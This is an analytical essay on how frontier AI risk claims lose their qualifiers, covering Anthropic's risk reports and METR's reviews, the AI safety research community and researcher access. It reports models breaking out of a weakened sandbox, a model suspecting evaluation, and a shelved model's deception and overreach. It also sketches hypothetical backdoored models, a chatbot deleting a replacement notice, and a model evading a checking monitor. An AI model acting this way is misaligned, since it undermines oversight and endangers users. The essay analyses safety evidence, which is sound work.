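The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time to piece together technical details, so the site has a plain-language summary view. When settings are missing, the summary displays the notice "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Latour and Woolgar would call this notice a modality, which the software adds to a score that the developer published without one. However, the notice depends on a fixed list of fields, so it can alert readers to a missing temperature setting but not to a tester's doubt if the list has no field for it.

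## Risk reports at frontier companies: what outside reviewers have seen

The evidence on risk reports comes from the companies' own documents and from evaluators with partial access, not from ethnography, so it shows little about how staff settled the wording. It is still the closest available view of how developers make their strongest claims, such as that a model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The best-documented case is an Anthropic report from August 2026, because METR read both the public version and a private one.

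### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of its four risk ratings had worsened since February, though neither was above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might act against its developers' intentions, rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research and development (R&D) stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its models now scored near the top of its best tests.

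The worry about automated R&D is that AI could speed up model development so much that safety work can't keep pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this at twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the public claim that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version of Anthropic's report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic wrote "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

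The public sentence matches the central estimate, but it leaves out how close that estimate was to two and the admission that the true figure might be higher. It also leaves out Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high, which would have reassured readers. Anthropic thus presented an uncertain estimate close to its threshold as simply below it. METR thought this understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

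In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the "low" rating for catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July. But the evaluators thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had been harsher about the February report, concluding in May that the evidence in its section on automated R&D did not adequately support the section's conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff about their use of the models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

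### What METR saw

METR based its November review on a much larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

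METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Outsiders who track only product launches can miss a model that has been helping with research inside the company for months.

METR's access was limited. It worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

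METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Not every METR review of a risk report involves this level of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

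### How METR reached its estimate

The main public evidence is a composite score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast this score had grown in two periods:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 / growth per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was about 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

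The acceleration estimate depends on growth in the earlier period as well as the recent one. If a score grew by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration is 1.9 (19 / 10). But if the earlier period was unusually slow and 13 points a year would have been normal, the acceleration measured against that normal rate is only about 1.5 (19 / 13). METR listed a slow stretch before late 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high. The company's benchmarks were also becoming saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

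When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. It gave two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Unreleased models had the opposite effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, while the internal ones make a lasting acceleration more convincing. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

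METR combined the index with interviews and with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

They also had to judge how much of this was due to AI. One researcher said that staff had often left ideas untested if they needed a day or two of programming, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may also speed up by less than that, because a programmer who finishes in an hour may still wait a week for a training run.

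METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8, which is short of a doubling. But staff probably had some help from AI before October 2025, so comparing with a period without AI assistance could give a higher figure. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold therefore depends on how the threshold is defined as well as on the data.

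Anthropic's own private version gives stronger evidence against its August sentence than METR's finding about October does. METR's finding does not by itself prove the sentence wrong, because it covers a later month and measures how fast the models improved, whereas the sentence was about how fast staff did research.

The table lists the qualifiers in four accounts of the speed-up.

| Account | Wording | Qualifiers |
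|---|---|---|
| Private version of the August report | Just below 2, though "plausible" that it is above | A central estimate, its likely direction of error and the possibility that the threshold had been passed |
| Public version | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Only the comparison with 2 |
| METR's assessment | Around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks | The type of task, the period of comparison, a range of 1.3 to 3, and the redactions |
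| Opening of the Associated Press story | Around twice as quickly as a year ago | "Around" |

The last row comes from *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), which mentions well-specified tasks further down. Mowshowitz keeps METR's range but changes its meaning by labelling it "CI", for confidence interval. METR had said that figures from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it, so the label makes a judgement look like a statistical calculation.

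### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

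Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but he also gave that reason and argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

The reason for the redactions is plausible, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a guide to it could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. The missing evidence might not have settled the question anyway, because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

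Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for the wording in August. METR's calculation of 1.97 came from the private report, and Anthropic did not redact it in November, although it had the right to. The company may have considered the figure more sensitive three months earlier, but it could have written "about two, and possibly more" without disclosing anything about how it trains its models.

### The threshold statement of 10 November

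Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because the threshold, which serves as an early warning, applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. But the wording also let Anthropic accept that the threshold applied without conceding that METR was right about the July models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further than the filing. It looked to her, from reading the assessment and the policy, as if the threshold had already been crossed.

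Readers told only that "Anthropic has met its threshold" could take this as an admission about current models, when the company was relying on a forecast. Reporting only that "Anthropic has not observed a doubling" would also mislead them, because the company had accepted that the threshold applied.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

The day before the filing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from it as low. Help Net Security (November 2026) gave some of the test results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A sandbox is an isolated environment that is meant to contain a program. In a deliberately weakened one, models used credentials or files from outside it at these rates:

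| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but the difference of 0.2 percentage points from Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much unless the number of scenarios was enormous. With 1,000 scenarios for each model, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.5 points.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in a separate British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. That rate does not show how often the model believed it was being tested, or whether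 suspicion changed its behaviour.

Suppose the invented company tests a model in 100 scenarios. The model misbehaves in three and suspects a test in 90. If it misbehaves at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test, the rate of about 3 per cent may hold in ordinary use. If all three cases are among the ten scenarios in which it suspected nothing, the rate without suspicion is 30 per cent. The company could publish the two rates separately, though the rate without suspicion would be very imprecise because it is based on only ten scenarios.

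The fuller account of Mythos 5.2 therefore has at least three qualifiers: the weakened sandbox, the comparison with earlier models and the model's suspicion of tests. The 3.1 per cent may overstate the danger, because a properly secured system would give the model fewer opportunities, but it would understate the danger if the model's behaviour depends on whether it suspects a test. The word "low" conveys none of these qualifiers. The headline keeps the comparison, as "less sandbox-breaking behavior", but omits which model it is being compared with.

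Anthropic had also rated misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" in August, in a report that covered the weeks after Mythos 5 came out in June. It thus used the same word for models with failure rates of 39 and 3.1 per cent on this test. The ratings may still be consistent, because they also depend on what a model can do, where people use it and which safeguards surround it. But someone who follows only the ratings would see no change between the two.

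### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of doubtful test results, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

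In this case, a leading developer gave up a planned launch because of its own tests, while its competitors were releasing new models. This is an important counterexample to the charge of security theatre, since none of Feffer and Sinha's six exercises had stopped a release. It also fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that bad scores influenced a launch more than good ones did.

This case is much less documented than Anthropic's. Developers write system cards for models they release, so a shelved model usually has no full document to compare with the announcement. The published qualifiers were the kind of test, the fact that the standards were the company's own, and the two types of bad behaviour. Readers can't work out from these how often the model misbehaved or how far it fell below the standard. Staff may also have disagreed about the decision, but a statement from the safety chief would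 be unlikely to show it.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. If it had published results for this model and the shelved one on the same tests, outsiders could see whether the later model had improved or had met a different standard. The decision to shelve the earlier model shows that test results could stop a release, but not that the tests would identify every model that should be stopped.

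### The case for publishing and the case against relying on it

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace.

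Risk reports have also included facts that reflect badly on the company. In Section 4 of the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Uplift trials cannot provide this kind of information, because a trial may show how much help a model could give but not whether the safeguards were switched on. Most press coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating instead, so readers of the news could easily miss the disclosure about the filters.

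Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of risk reports at first, because the company revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He added the condition that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers cannot check that from the public document, which is the main argument for letting an outsider read the private one.

Critics reply that the evaluators' access does not make the public evidence any stronger. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objects to another survey figure. Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish the question and say how long staff had spent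 answering it. Redwood also suggested that the company could stop including such surveys in its system cards if it did not think they were very informative.

An evaluator also has to protect its access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. It still criticised the redactions in the same month that Anthropic planned to list its shares, which is some evidence of independence. But METR says the public still has to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

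Anthropic has changed how it handles redactions since its first risk report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from redacted and unredacted drafts, and Anthropic asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR warned at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. By November 2026, METR had far more data and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on information they could not see.

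Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would help more with claims such as the 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which another team could try to reproduce, than with an estimate that depends on private forecasts and 15 interviews. For that kind of evidence, Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full assessment without revealing it to the company's competitors.

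## The AI safety research community: how shared habits decide what counts as evidence

Some of the people who write and review risk reports belong to a research community that is older than most of the companies. Its members share habits for deciding which risks deserve study and which results are convincing, so they may settle or overlook some doubts before any company tests a model.

The main study of these habits is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. Two of them, Ahlawat and Winecoff, also wrote *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Ahmed and colleagues argue that web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions hold together a single community with its own epistemic culture, or shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The community's founding ideas come from effective altruism (a movement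 that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to future people), and the study of risks to human survival.

Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his Future Fund. The fund closed after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community kept growing. The study did not examine other research communities in depth, so it can't show how unusual the habits of AI safety researchers are. CITP, a Princeton research centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, also announced a second project, on the working practices of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend.

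### From a moral concern to a number

The community starts partly from the moral argument that even a small chance of human extinction matters a great deal if extinction would also prevent a vast number of future lives. Anyone who accepts this argument will want to know how small the chance is. There are no past cases of AI causing such a disaster, so forecasters have to rely on arguments and judgement.

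In 2022 the Future Fund estimated a 15 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or lose much of its future potential through loss of control of AI, assuming that somebody developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved this figure down to 7 per cent or up to 35.

The fund was more open about its beliefs than most funders are, and it would pay for reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones. To win, an entry had to lower the fund's estimate, measured in odds, by a factor of about 2.3 or raise it by a factor of about 3.1, so a reassuring argument needed a slightly smaller shift. But entries had to change the fund's own opinion, and entrants had to post their work, or a link to it, on one of three forums that the community already used. An economist or historian who did not read those forums would probably never have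 heard of the prize.

Other prizes were for technical work. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when another answer would look better to its trainers. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, so more than a quarter of the proposals won money. The prizes were for proposed algorithms, so an award was evidence that the judges found an idea promising, but not that it worked.

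Prizes can also influence which tests exist. The Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* describes a competition that rewarded new safety benchmarks in 2024 and 2025 and excluded any released before it opened. This rule is a reasonable way to attract new work, but it does nothing to keep older benchmarks up to date. Prizes were still in use in June 2026, when FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* offered about $200,000 for ways of using AI to build reliable knowledge bases.

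The forum post *AI safety prizes* expresses doubt that anyone could specify a solution to the alignment problem in enough detail for an ordinary technical prize. It describes one alternative, a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of AI safety researchers agrees with a high degree of certainty that the problem is solved. Their agreement would then be the test of whether AI was safe. This may be hard to avoid without an outside measurement, but it makes the choice of panel very important.

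Forecasts of this kind have reached legislators. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, asked each participant for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Schumer could learn from the answers how worried they were, but not what each meant by doom or how many had formed their views from the same few arguments.

Ahmed thinks that policymakers who give in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety neglect problems they could solve now. She points out, for example, that instructions for biological weapons have been on the internet since it began. But uplift studies have not settled how much AI adds to those instructions, so her objection also depends on an uncertain judgement about risk.

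### Forums and funding

Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years find journals too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Many alignment researchers post their findings first, or only, on LessWrong, a forum where they can get detailed comments quickly. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, so working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in.

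Under this arrangement, reputation partly takes the place of peer review. This can work well, because a reader who has followed someone's posts for years knows more about that person's reliability than an anonymous referee would. It works less well when a good objection comes from someone readers don't know. Peer review in computer science also has serious faults, including overworked referees who have ChatGPT do their reviews.

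Money and friendship also connect the people who assess each other's work. According to Transformer, the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, but they make it harder to tell how many people have judged it independently. If ten researchers endorse a result after reading the same post by a friend they trust, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion.

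Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors had used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of teaching without looking into the ideas behind the money. She also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She gave no count, so the practice could be common or confined to a few threads. Requiring papers to name their funders would reveal some of these links.

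### Four ways to make a speculative risk visible

Experiments can reach a wider audience than forecasts and forum posts, which persuade people who already accept the arguments. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, examines how technical experiments make speculative risks about rogue AI tangible, and identifies "behavioral signatures, microcosms, existence proofs, and stress tests". The abstract does not define these terms, but the invented company could easily try each of them in its ordinary sense.

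A behavioural signature is a visible pattern that researchers take as a sign of something hidden, such as an intention. The company could ask its chatbot about overdoses 1,000 times and mention in half of the conversations that staff will read the answers. Suppose it gives 5 dangerous answers in the 500 conversations that mention staff and 30 in the other 500. The difference is too large to be chance, so the mention of staff affects the chatbot's behaviour. But the chatbot may not be hiding anything, because the word "staff" could lead it to imitate the careful style of hospital documents. The testers could check this with an equally formal message saying that nobody will read the answers.

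A microcosm is a small artificial world that researchers build to stand in for a larger one. For example, a chatbot might run a simulated pharmacy and find an email saying that another model will replace it tomorrow. If it deletes the email in 20 of 100 runs, the researchers can remove the threat of replacement and see whether the deletions stop, which they could hardly do in a real pharmacy. They can establish what causes the behaviour in the simulation, but they cannot conclude that a fifth of real pharmacies would have the problem, because they wrote the scenario and the model's training data may include similar fiction.

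An existence proof, as in red-teaming, shows only that something can happen. Researchers could train a small model to give correct drug doses until a certain date and wrong ones afterwards, then put it through the usual safety training. If the fault survives, the training doesn't always remove such faults. But because the researchers put the fault there, the experiment doesn't show how often one would develop by itself.

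A stress test subjects a safeguard to harsher conditions than its makers expect in normal use. For example, a team might tell a chatbot to slip wrong doses past a program that checks its answers. If the program catches 190 of 200, the developers have ten failures to study and a 5 per cent miss rate they can compare with another safeguard's. That rate applies only to this model and this team's instructions. A later model that deceives more skilfully could get many more wrong doses past the same program.

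In all four cases, the conclusion depends on a few words that are easily dropped. For example, "a model can hide a fault when researchers train it to" may become "models hide faults". Transformer quotes researchers who fear this is happening in work on "scheming", where an AI system pursues hidden aims. They compare this work with studies of ape language fifty years ago, and warn that worried researchers may "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". They also note that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence. Readers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing an experiment because it is artificial, although a fault that exists only in the laboratory today may be a useful warning.

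The sociologists describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments can cooperate without agreeing on everything. They do not regard the field's ambiguities as signs of immaturity or deception. Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser had presented part of this argument earlier, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), using 168 job advertisements from the careers site 80,000 Hours. Employers wanted people who combined academic rigour with industry innovation, and independent thought with teamwork. The site has close ties to effective altruism, so its advertisements may not represent safety jobs in general, and advertisements are better evidence of the image an employer wants to present than of whom it hires. The ambiguity probably helps people to cooperate, but it also means that a company can cite a stress test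 as proof that its safeguards work while a campaigner cites the same test as proof that they fail.

### What safety papers measure

*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the evidence in 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from conferences between 2020 and 2025. Automated metrics were part of the evidence in 93.8 per cent of the safety papers and 68.5 per cent of the ethics papers. Only about 1 per cent of the safety papers studied people, and 0.4 per cent, or about nine papers, audited a system. Nearly all the safety papers came from conferences on machine learning and language processing, where automated metrics are normal, so the habit may come as much from computer science as from AI safety. The count also leaves out work not presented at conferences, such as some company reports.

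Researchers may want different kinds of evidence from those they produce. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. They asked how useful studies of people would be for four risks, compared with methods such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers favoured studies of people less than researchers on the social side did. By the survey's estimates, though, technical researchers still preferred studies of people for a serious present-day risk, by 0.42 points (0.74 − 0.32), and rated the two approaches about equally for human extinction (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09). Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, so the field as a whole may be less sympathetic to studies of people.

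Cost explains part of the gap between what researchers value and what they do. One interviewee abandoned a study of people that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Training matters too. A technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was "easier to manipulate" than numbers, and another said that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss her studies of people as "woman" research. Yet some of the sharpest criticism of numbers came from technical researchers, including one in industry who complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then declare it "the metric for goodness".

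Safety and ethics researchers also tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and mapped their co-authorships. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps.

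The 83.1 per cent needs a qualifier. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 1,233 were purely safety researchers, 1,003 were purely ethics researchers, and 2,328 (51 per cent) had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These are consistent with 83.1 per cent only if the calculation leaves out everyone with a mixed record:

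- For every collaboration between the camps, there are 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics.
- The share within one camp is (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1 per cent.

If the specialists had chosen partners at random, about 51 per cent of their collaborations would have stayed within one camp, so the separation between them is real. But the largest group of regular authors used the vocabulary of both camps. A single keyword was enough to count an author as mixed, so some of them may only have mentioned fairness in a safety paper.

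The two camps also disagree about priorities. Ethics researchers argue that speculative disasters draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers reply that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways of dealing with such tensions: confronting the other side, ignoring it, working separately alongside it, or looking for shared problems.

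### Insularity and internal disagreement

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) partly tests how uniform the community is, using 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of the experts accepted to some degree the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. One expert, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models.

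The interviewees also criticised their own movement for insularity, too little independent thought, too much reliance on theoretical argument, and support for the leading AI companies, which they said had encouraged a race between those companies. Some of these complaints match Ahmed's.

The interviews probably overstate disagreement in some ways. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and asked them to set aside what others thought and answer from their own view of the world. People who disagree in such an interview may still defer to the same few colleagues when they choose a research topic. But the interviews also lack one strong dissenting view, because nobody was available from MIRI, an influential older organisation that several interviewees criticised. Everyone who took part was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could threaten human survival. The interviews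 therefore could not show disagreement about whether the danger deserves this much attention, although they show a good deal of disagreement about how a disaster might happen and what to do.

The write-up states its weaknesses unusually openly. Its chart of how many major breakthroughs separate current models from human-level AI has a caption explaining that the data combine direct answers with guesses made "from the vibe of the conversation". Anyone who copied the chart without the caption would lose that explanation.

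Critics of the community see a small group whose members fund, hire and cite each other, and who may mistake agreement among friends for confirmation. Defenders can reply that anyone may read the arguments on public forums, and that members openly disagree about major research programmes. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its internal workings. He called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Interpretability of all kinds accounted for 35 per cent of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, so he was criticising one of the field's main activities. Defenders can also argue that the community did not entirely choose its isolation, since most academics dismissed the subject until recently as "very fringe", in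 the words of the AI professor David Krueger.

Ahmed's paper came out of a somewhat similar situation, a special issue whose contributors had struggled to publish work about power in AI and who reviewed each other's papers. One of the editors, Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that earlier referees had found some of the papers too negative or too general about people, which he considered unfair. Sympathetic reviewers may have improved the arguments, but they were less likely to ask whether rival communities behaved in the same way. The AI safety researchers offered little criticism either. When a reader shared the paper's abstract and introduction on one of the community's forums, the three comments were about readability and formatting, not the findings.

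Both sides seem partly right, because a community can argue openly and still be insular. People who share a premise can argue fiercely about what follows from it and catch many of each other's mistakes. They are much less likely to find a mistake in the premise itself, so they need critics who don't share it.

### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles that would make safety claims depend less on trust. They include releasing data and code, reporting negative results and funding, getting independent verification, and keeping a running list of what researchers still don't know. The requirements increase with the stakes. Early conjectures need only clear labels, a disclosure of conflicts of interest and a simple version of the list. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs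 an independent replication or a hostile test by outsiders, and a claim used to justify releasing a model must normally meet all eight principles.

Under this scheme, the hypothetical company could publish its date-triggered model as an ordinary research result. It would need outside verification before claiming that its checking program made catastrophic failures less likely, and it would have to meet the full requirements if it used that claim to justify a release.

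Navaie accepts that some material is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Researchers could share it with approved outsiders or delay its release, but a committee would have to sign a public record stating that material had been withheld and when, or under what condition, the decision would be reconsidered. Readers of Anthropic's redacted reports would at least learn who made each decision and when it might change.

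To show the need for the code, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The test was also hard to pass, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, and searching later work for replications would be fairer. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

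The code could help most with lost qualifiers, since researchers would have to state what a result does and does not imply. It would help less with close networks. The committee that decides on secrecy must include an outside expert and a safety reviewer with no part in the study, but both could share the researchers' funder and friends. Navaie acknowledges that adoption is also difficult, because a laboratory that is alone in following the code bears the cost and delay while its rivals publish. Journals and funders could reduce that disadvantage by requiring the same evidence from everyone.

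## Access to AI companies and the bias of insiders and outsiders

Navaie's code would require outsiders to check the most important safety claims. Social researchers who want to learn how companies arrive at such claims struggle to get access in the first place, because most of the people they approach say no.

### Who agrees to take part

The table shows three interview studies for which the researchers reported how many people they had approached.

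| Study | Approached | Took part | People from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, on red-teaming datasets | 76 | 22 (29%) | 3 of the 16 invited |
| Paskov and colleagues, on uplift studies | 53 | 16 (30%) | 1 from an AI company; number invited not given |
| Ali and colleagues, on ethics staff | More than 150 | 25 (under 17%) | Most were current or former staff of technology companies |

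(Paskov and colleagues print their participation rate as 32.08 per cent, but that would be 17 people out of 53.)

Of the industry practitioners invited to take part in the red-teaming study, 19 per cent accepted, compared with 32 per cent of everyone else. With only 16 industry invitations, this gap could easily be due to chance, and at the higher rate about five industry practitioners would have accepted instead of three. The choice of whom to invite had more effect on who took part. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compiled the invitation list from public datasets and code, so it could not include company red teams that keep their prompts private. Of these public sources, 19 came from industry alone, 39 from universities alone, 34 from the two together and 15 from open-source communities.

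Paskov and colleagues started from published uplift studies and asked each interviewee to suggest others. In later rounds, interviewees often named people already on the list, so the team had probably found most of the experts this circle knew. But this method can miss people whose employers do not let them discuss their trials, since colleagues elsewhere may not know the trials exist.

### Why people in companies refuse

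Scheuerman's *In the Walled Garden* (2024) draws on five years of research on technology companies, including observation and interviews with 86 workers, to explain many such refusals. Many people feared breaking a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), often without knowing exactly what it covered. One woman who had left her company over ethical concerns had never talked about her time there. "The NDA is really the fear," she said. Some people agreed to an interview but then withdrew because of a new controversy at their company, at a time when their accounts might have been most useful.

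Others distrusted academics. A head of data science thought university researchers saw people in business as "greedy, moralless, soulless people". Some workers wanted Scheuerman to sign an NDA as well, which would have reassured them but could have prevented publication.

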